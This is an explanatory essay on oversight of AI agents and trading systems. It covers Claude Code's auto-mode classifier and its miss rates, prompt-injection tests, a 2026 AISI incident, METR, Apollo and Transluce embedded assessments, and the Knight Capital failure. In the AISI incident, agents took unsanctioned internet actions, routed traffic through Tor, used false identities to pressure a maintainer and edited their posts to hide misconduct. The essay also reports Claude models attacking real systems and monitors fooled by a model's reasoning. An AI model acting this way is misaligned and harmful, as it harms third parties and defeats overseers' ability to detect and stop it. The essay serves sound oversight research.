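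When people interrupt Claude, they are mostly steering it. In about a third of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Similarly, in a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers intervened more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

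Interrupting is a reasonable way to stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong problem, because most of the loss is still to come. It works poorly for a deletion, which may take a fraction of a second. The Patriot crews had 15 seconds to use their veto. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looked away for a minute could miss an entire turn. Letting Claude run and interrupting when necessary is therefore sensible only if something else checks for irreversible actions.

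### The limits of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic designed the comparison, sells the product and benefits when Claude works for longer without interruption. It says business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though the keenest users may have adopted it first. Anthropic's interest in the result doesn't make the experiment wrong, and a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for small flaws in the design to explain. But several features of the study affect how far the result applies.

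The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so a developer whose production database is at risk may read more carefully than they did. The study on rare targets found that people miss fewer of them when they are intrinsically motivated. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than real overreach. The classifier compares each action with what the user asked for, so a clearly dangerous command stands out in an unrelated task. Real overreach tends to arise from the task itself. For example, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels the job with the most similar name, which belongs to somebody else.

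The 52 real cases are a better test of this, and the classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, so the result doesn't conflict with the 11% in the experiment. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The sample also leaves out anything that nobody noticed, because it consists of actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later.

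Anthropic also examined sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flag each kind. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones, perhaps because automatic sessions run longer. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, so auto mode would have the higher overall rate. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or tasks. The comparison is consistent with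 the experiment but adds little evidence.

The safety company Apollo Research supplied synthetic attacks to test the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and files could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That result is mostly due to the models themselves, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode off, or about two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720.

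In the same test, the benefit of an automated check was clearer for a competitor's product, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

### What independent tests have found

No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment with the planted commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but notes that it still let through 11% of dangerous actions and wants more independent confirmation. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested an earlier version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate well above Anthropic's figure of 17%.

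Hossain and colleagues built a different automatic check and tested it with two small AI agents. It reduced the number of runs in which the agents carried out harmful actions from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the other, a drop of about 88% in each case. With the check, each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks, down from roughly 100. The result doesn't measure auto mode's own miss rate, but it supports the general claim that software can block most harmful actions without blocking much else.

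The most informative independent study tested what happens when software detects a problem but leaves the decision to a person. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no background in software supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned task and 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. In another group, a model allowed 8 actions and asked the participant about the other 10, including all 7 that went beyond the task.

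The model's detection was perfect, but people then approved 46% of the actions that went too far. The group that had to decide on every action approved 40%. A third group wrote its own rules in advance and did worst, because most of the rules required the assistant to ask for approval, and people approved two-thirds of those requests. Reducing the number of prompts from 18 to ten, most of which deserved refusal, wasn't enough to make people refuse.

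This counts in favour of auto mode's design, in which the classifier blocks first and the person is told only after repeated blocks. But if Yan's model had blocked all 10 actions it asked about, it would have stopped three of the 11 actions the task required, as well as every unwanted one.

Some of the "unwanted" actions may also have been welcome. One was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which more than four in five people in every group approved. Only the user can say whether they would like that call. This suggests that people should decide what they want, which is why they reject so many plans, while software checks for destructive commands. The hardest cases for auto mode are those where the danger depends on what the user meant.

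### High-stakes changes

Anthropic wrote in its first account of auto mode that the feature was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that switching to it was arguably a step backwards for someone who had approved every action carefully. In August, Anthropic again recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

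Its own experiment shows how hard this advice is to follow. Someone who has already answered fifty prompts that afternoon is likely to approve a production change whatever it contains. The advice can work if such prompts are rare and look different from the others. They could be rare, since the February study found that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public interface appeared irreversible, according to Latent Space. At that rate, a session of 250 actions would need a person's approval about twice, which would leave time for the fuller prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested. Auto mode doesn't accept approval at all for the most serious actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is hard to do absent-mindedly.

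People may also pay more attention when Claude Code hands control back to them after repeated blocks than when it shows a routine prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily spotted the mistakes that caused a visible failure, but often missed those that didn't, while remaining confident in their checking. Three blocks in a row are a visible sign of trouble. But the person who has to respond may not have looked at the session for an hour and has had little recent practice, as Bainbridge would have predicted. Anthropic hasn't published data on how well people decide at that point.

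The classifier and the testers both missed 110 of the planted commands. In real work, developers can learn about such actions only by checking afterwards, which requires a record and someone to read it. About half of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues check the result once the agent has finished. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers combine review afterwards with limits set beforehand, joint planning and live monitoring. But a command that copied a password may leave no trace in the result, and only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey log or audit their agents' actions.

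## Checking AI laboratories' records after the fact

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities, ran a cybersecurity test of AI agents. Neither a person nor a classifier approved the agents' actions. To find out how much the models could do, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that their developers use to block misuse. Seven models made 122 attempts to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those attempts took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them directed at real people and organisations.

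Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

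### Three days to notice and an hour to stop

| When (2026) | What happened | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| From 25 July | Agents took unsanctioned actions. AISI had transcripts of the runs, but no monitor built to watch them live | Prevent the later actions, if anyone had noticed |
| 28 July, morning | Security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team began reading the agent's activity within minutes | Stop the runs |
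| Within an hour of the alert | AISI ended every run and isolated the machines | Remove what the agents had left online |
| The following hours and days | AISI reviewed all 122 runs and catalogued the 19 actions | Warn the people affected |
| October | AISI reported on replays of the recorded scenario | Learn why it happened |

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, adds that AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users later on 28 July and briefed the authorities.

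The earliest actions therefore went undetected for about three days, and the response then took an hour. If the first action came 72 hours before the alert, an instant response would have shortened the episode by just over 1%, while an alert after 24 hours would have shortened it by about two-thirds.

AISI was also lucky to get the alert when it did. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, and general security monitoring picked up the unusual traffic. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued until someone complained or read the transcripts.

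AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted. But by then those users had read the messages, and later agents had used accounts that an earlier one had left for them. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, other people could have installed it, and deleting the original would not have removed their copies. Someone who had no part in the test prevented this worst case through an ordinary review of the pull request.

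AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen, and its staff will have to justify internet access for each test. It will also check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Such mistakes don't fully explain the conduct, because agents in other runs had what they needed and still went beyond what was permitted.

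### What a replay can show

A transcript shows what an agent did on one occasion. To find out why, researchers can restart the model from a point in the recorded run, change one piece of information and see whether it acts differently.

AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, left it uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people. The institute's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes replays in which researchers told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. This didn't make it attack less often, yet when researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for what happened in July. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested,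 so the improvement may not carry over fully to real situations.

Replays also changed Anthropic's account of its own incidents. In four cases, Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access but, through a misconfiguration, did. When Anthropic disclosed three of these on 30 July, it called them closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It later replayed them:

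- Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- An internal research model had stopped in the original run as soon as it worked out that the systems were real. In most of the replays it carried on.

The last result is a good argument for replaying. Someone who read only the transcript would have counted the internal model's decision to stop as evidence of a working safeguard, when it may have been luck. Anthropic now describes the incidents as misalignment, meaning that the models didn't act as their developers intended. It attributes them to recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Its earlier reading of the same transcripts had relied too heavily on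 the model's own explanation of what it was doing.

### Why models have to do the reading

The AISI review covered more than 212,000 messages, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. One person spending 20 seconds on each message would need almost 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading and catalogued the actions much sooner.

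A laboratory's records are far larger. Anthropic found its first three incidents by having an agent search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which the company discovered in August while assembling material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. The fourth incident, from January, was in that set. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those.

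A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work to read the 9.2 million, and about 4,000 years to read all 481 million. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) indicates that laboratories also routinely have models review recorded sessions from inside the company.

The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but finding the known incidents is a weak test of the search because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A model that reads transcripts will also miss some incidents. In another test, Anthropic found that some of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. StrongDM's judging models have a similar weakness if they misinterpret something in the same way as the agents that write the code.

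Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the model has cleared helps little when incidents are so rare. If people read 3,000 and find nothing, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contains an incident, but a set of 9.2 million could still contain up to about 9,000. They would learn more by searching again in different places or for different signs.

### METR's proposal for an outside assessment

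In October 2026 METR proposed a two-step assessment. Outside assessors first survey the misbehaviour a laboratory has found in its internal records, then test whether those records understate the risk. The records could understate it because a monitor missed something, nobody searched the right transcripts, or the model hasn't yet encountered the situation that would bring out the behaviour.

A second search can give a rough estimate of how many incidents the first one missed. Suppose a laboratory has a list of 40 incidents. Assessors search the same transcripts independently and find 30, of which 20 are already on the list. The laboratory had caught two-thirds of the incidents the assessors found. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the true number is about 60 (40 ÷ 2/3). But if both searches rely on similar models, they will tend to find and miss the same incidents, and the estimate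 will be too low. This is a reason to let assessors use their own tools and choose what to look for.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI shows what access this kind of work takes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, including any failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. It gets access to:

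- monitoring records, which show what OpenAI has already found;
- transcripts from training and testing, in which METR can search for what the monitors missed;
- checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model that METR can run in situations the records don't include.

OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of the monitors, which METR had earlier tried to find weaknesses in. At Anthropic, METR is investigating the four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

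These checks depend on accurate records. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that laboratories should treat the systems that record and display an agent's work as critical to security, because a capable agent might tamper with them. Rein thinks current models are still fairly bad at hiding misconduct, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence. But when someone publicly challenged the agent in AISI's test, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless, so anyone relying on the public page alone would have seen the edited version. An event log like Shopify's, to which the system only adds entries, helps as long as the agent can't write to the log by another route.

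### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it lets outsiders read the material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto what METR publishes, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

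METR's earlier terms were weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report when writing their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review was published five days after the announcement but agreed before it. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block it, but made no redactions.

METR worked on better terms for its next major publication, which had far more redactions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly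 to analyse the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One measurement METR could publish used Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so this measurement isn't enough on its own to establish the conclusion.

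METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and explain whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

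The earlier lack of redactions was probably due to there being little to redact, rather than to greater openness by Anthropic. A review based on one report contains little that a competitor could use, whereas data on how Anthropic speeds up its research would be valuable to all its competitors. The company therefore has more to withhold when it gives assessors more access.

Anthropic has a serious argument for withholding this evidence. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could accelerate the progress that METR was investigating. But redaction also hides it from other experts who might read it differently, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly against relying on opaque judgement. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" or "auditing"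 a laboratory's safety because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Accountants have agreed methods for checking accounts, so they can certify ones the public never sees, but METR has no comparable standard to apply.

Outside reviewers found something in Anthropic's private risk report that the public couldn't have discovered. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Describing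 1.97 as less than a doubling is technically correct, but misleading about how close the company was to one.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing doesn't establish that METR's review prompted the decision.

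### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. All four study AI safety or the inner workings of models. Goodfire's job is the least like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the measures that keep it or its successors under control. Apollo wants to know whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether people could detect it by reading a model's reasoning. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months.

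Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can read | What the company can hold back | What outsiders can disclose about the limits |
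|---|---|---|---|
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Extensive internal data and interviews | Any non-public information | Whether redactions affected the findings |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, and remarks by employees that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How the limits affected its conclusions |
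| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected tests and many transcripts | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Requests for access, refusals and important effects of redactions |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay may be sensible if a report describes a weakness that OpenAI has not yet fixed. But the company keeps training and using its models during the delay, so a finding can be out of date by the time the public can respond to it.

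The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because Transluce will examine at least one such model, and if it behaves worse than the released ones, the public report can't include that result. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take disputes, so at least one group outside the research teams will have the full evidence. The same arrangement would be useful for METR's redacted findings at Anthropic, preferably with a recipient that has its own technical experts.

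OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-like access in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers had the same complaint about the whole programme. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good assessors and valuable investigations but didn't keep the pledge.

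By 4 December Apollo was objecting in public. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo could perhaps answer its question about training for that one model. It couldn't find out whether models attempt subversion during internal use, because those records come from after training. Apollo's right to explain its limits in public has at least let outsiders learn of the dispute months before the final report.

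### Reading the record without the power to stop

AISI could end its test within an hour because it ran the test and controlled the machines. An evaluator inside a laboratory can read about a dangerous training run but has to persuade the company to stop it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR isn't, because it has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Embedded evaluators have similar access but less power, because a bank supervisor works for a regulator that can restrict the bank's business, and the bank can't end the arrangement when it dislikes a finding.

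Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in treating METR as no check at all. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR, before METR had investigated anything. A company is also likely to write a more careful risk report if it expects an outsider to compare the public and private versions. But these effects depend on Anthropic continuing to cooperate, and they are weakest when Anthropic would lose the most by acting on a finding.

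People with the power to stop a system can be slow to use it. In an OpenAI case that Rein cites, monitoring software flagged an agent's misconduct within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to end the run. The reviewer may have needed to understand the behaviour first, or to find someone who was allowed to end the run. In AISI's case, nearly all of the delay came before anyone noticed, so better detection would have saved days. It would have saved OpenAI only minutes, and OpenAI might have gained more from a rule that any reviewer can pause a run before investigating.

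Outside assessment is slower still. METR published its findings on Anthropic's rate of progress 12 weeks after starting work. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, its models improved in those 12 weeks as much as they once did in 24. An annual assessment would be almost useless for deciding whether to pause a particular training run, but it could still show whether the company's monitoring and public reports can be trusted.

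Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A laboratory could give the findings more influence without giving evaluators a general veto. For example, it could agree in advance to pause internal use of a model if evaluators find that its monitors missed more than a set share of serious incidents, and to resume only after a repeat test. Evaluators can be wrong, so the agreement would need a quick way to challenge a finding. But a laboratory that broke the agreement would have to explain why publicly, which is harder than ignoring a recommendation.

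Laboratories have slowed down voluntarily. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the summer's incidents. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic postponed its next large training run in early December until at least January 2027 and introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model. Two weeks is too short for an assessment like METR's, but long enough for software to search a great many transcripts and for people to replay the worst of them.

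## Knight Capital and the US record of every trade

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost about $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because its software kept buying and selling shares for customers whose orders it had already filled. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it. OpenAI took more than three times as long to end its agent's run, but Knight had to pay for the positions its software was building up, and 45 minutes pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports.

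The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### The eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, an automatic router called SMARS, took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send out ten orders for 100, and it had to stop once the purchases added up to 1,000. The failure took nine years to put together:

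1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the program that counted filled shares. Power Peg had relied on that count to know when to stop. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time.
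4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule that a second person should check, and nobody noticed.
5. On 1 August orders with the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg.

Without its count, Power Peg ran as an open loop. It bought the customer's 1,000 shares and then kept buying. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete but didn't pass this on to SMARS.

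SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, almost 1,500 a second. The trades covered 397 million shares, an average of 1.9 million per customer order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares short, which it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, so other investors got better or worse prices than they should have.

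### Ninety-seven emails

Knight's computers had produced evidence of the fault well before the market opened at 9:30. Some customers had sent orders for the pre-market session, and from 8:01 these orders caused an internal system to send automatic emails to a group of Knight staff. The emails mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The staff received 97 of them before the market opened.

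Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to work out what was wrong. The SEC concluded that the messages had given Knight a chance to find and fix the fault in time, and that a procedure for including them in its monitoring could have prevented the episode.

Someone could easily have skimmed past the emails, because "disabled" is how a reader would expect a function the firm had dropped nine years earlier to be described. To notice the problem, a reader would have had to ask why a discontinued function was producing errors at all on the morning of a launch. The emails were searchable and arrived without delay, but Knight had not assigned anyone to compare them with what a healthy system should produce.

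If every automatic email had set off an alarm, staff would probably have learned to dismiss the alarms, as doctors do with warnings about drug interactions. Software could instead have raised an alarm when a type of error appeared for the first time in months, and kept SMARS off the market until a person had explained the error. False alarms would sometimes delay a healthy system, and a broker that misses the opening annoys its customers and loses some business, but that loss is small compared with $460 million.

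### The repair that spread the fault

Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account. This was much faster than in the AI Security Institute's test, where three days passed before anyone noticed. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading.

In one attempt at a repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. The new code had kept those servers from running Power Peg. Incoming orders still had the flag, so without the new code they set off Power Peg on those seven servers too. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first step, and the trouble had started on the new code's first day of live use.

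Disconnecting SMARS would have worked whatever the cause. If the loss built up evenly, it came to

$460 million / 45 minutes = about $10.2 million a minute.

A stop after five minutes would then have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved $409 million. The saving might well have been larger, because the fault was probably still on one server in the first minutes. The estimate is rough because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight sold the shares.

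Someone deciding whether to disconnect would have known none of this. SMARS carried at least 1% of US share trading, and anyone who disconnected it over a false alarm would have had to explain why customers' orders had not gone through. That is a good reason to write down in advance the position size or number of trades at which anyone on duty must disconnect the system before investigating.

Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). A group of firms including its rival Getco rescued Knight, which merged with Getco the following year.

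### The Market Access Rule

The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent this. It had adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011, more than a year before Knight's failure. The rule covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. They need controls that can reject an order before it leaves the firm if

- it would take the broker or one of its customers over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
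- its price or size is outside a reasonable range;
- it appears to duplicate an earlier order.

The broker must also review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive has to certify that they comply. Knight had safeguards of several kinds, but none of them could halt SMARS:

| Safeguard | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Knight hadn't linked the limit to the software that sent orders |
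| PMON, a screen showing the firm's positions after each trade | It sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction |
| Checks on orders before they reached SMARS | The customers' orders were fine, and the fault came later |

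Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales together. If they grew at a steady pace, they increased by about $2.5 million a second and passed the account's $2 million limit within the first second. An automatic limit that low might also have halted SMARS on ordinary busy days, because the account collected miscellaneous positions from several sources. Even an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the trading after about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million.

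A still simpler control would have compared the orders SMARS sent out with the orders it received. Once SMARS had bought 1,000 shares for a customer who wanted 1,000, any further purchase for that order was wrong, and software could have blocked it without anyone knowing that Power Peg existed. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale's summary of the SEC order, describes the need for controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. One of Knight's trading groups already had such controls, in strategies that shut down automatically when their profits or losses passed a limit.

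Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. But in that review it mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to its disaster-recovery checklist, but didn't ask whether another system could also send unintended orders. OpenAI's coding team runs the same risk when it responds to an incident by adding a single rule.

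The Market Access Rule therefore requires checks on orders before they reach the market, but leaves each broker to choose its own limits and check its own controls. The SEC established that Knight's controls were inadequate only after Knight had lost the money. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. The settlement was less than 3% of what the failure cost Knight, so any broker that understood the danger already had a much stronger reason than the penalty to install proper limits, and Knight's managers believed they had done so.

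### Following an order across markets

In July 2012, two weeks before Knight's failure, the SEC adopted a rule requiring the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders and trades in US shares and listed options. Regulators query it after the trading has happened. It isn't connected to the systems that send orders, so it couldn't have stopped Knight even if it had already existed.

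The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how regulators got trading data before the consolidated audit trail. For decades they sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper. An electronic version followed in the late 1980s, and some markets later got their own audit trails. Combining these sources to follow one order was slow and error-prone because they used different formats and often had no common reference number.

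Brokers and exchanges now report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. The database links the reports on an order into a chain and gives the chain a single number. It also gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one person's trading across several brokers.

The audit trail matters most for detecting manipulation such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders without intending to carry them out. For example, a trader who wants to buy shares cheaply on one exchange might place large sell orders on another. Other investors take these orders as a sign that the price is about to fall, and the price drops. The trader then buys the shares and cancels the sell orders. The electronic questionnaires cover only completed trades, so they would show an ordinary purchase. The audit trail also shows the cancelled orders, and it is now regulators' only source of order-level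 information across markets.

A record that regulators read months later can still deter spoofing, because a trader who expects to be caught may not try it. But the prospect of an investigation couldn't have made Knight's software any safer on the day, because the $460 million loss was an accident involving old code on a server. For accidents like this, the record mainly helps regulators reconstruct what happened and decide whether the limits in the Market Access Rule are good enough.

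### The cost of the trail

The exchanges reported in July 2024 that the trail was complete, 12 years after the SEC ordered it. In 2016 the SEC expected the trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million.

Much of the difference comes from the amount of data. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the trail took in 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times as many. The planners expected to pay about $3.80 per million records, while the 2025 budget comes to about $1.60 per million at the 2024 volume. The trail is therefore cheaper per record than planned, but the planners underestimated the number of records. Options account for much of the extra data. On a typical day in January 2017 the options market produced about 8.8 billion price quotes, and by March 2025 it produced almost 244 billion.

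Critics reply that the database doesn't need to hold all of this. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, told the SEC that it was "unnecessarily large and complex". A group of trading firms wants to end the double reporting of orders that brokers send to exchanges. That would save money, but regulators could no longer check two independent reports of the same order against each other.

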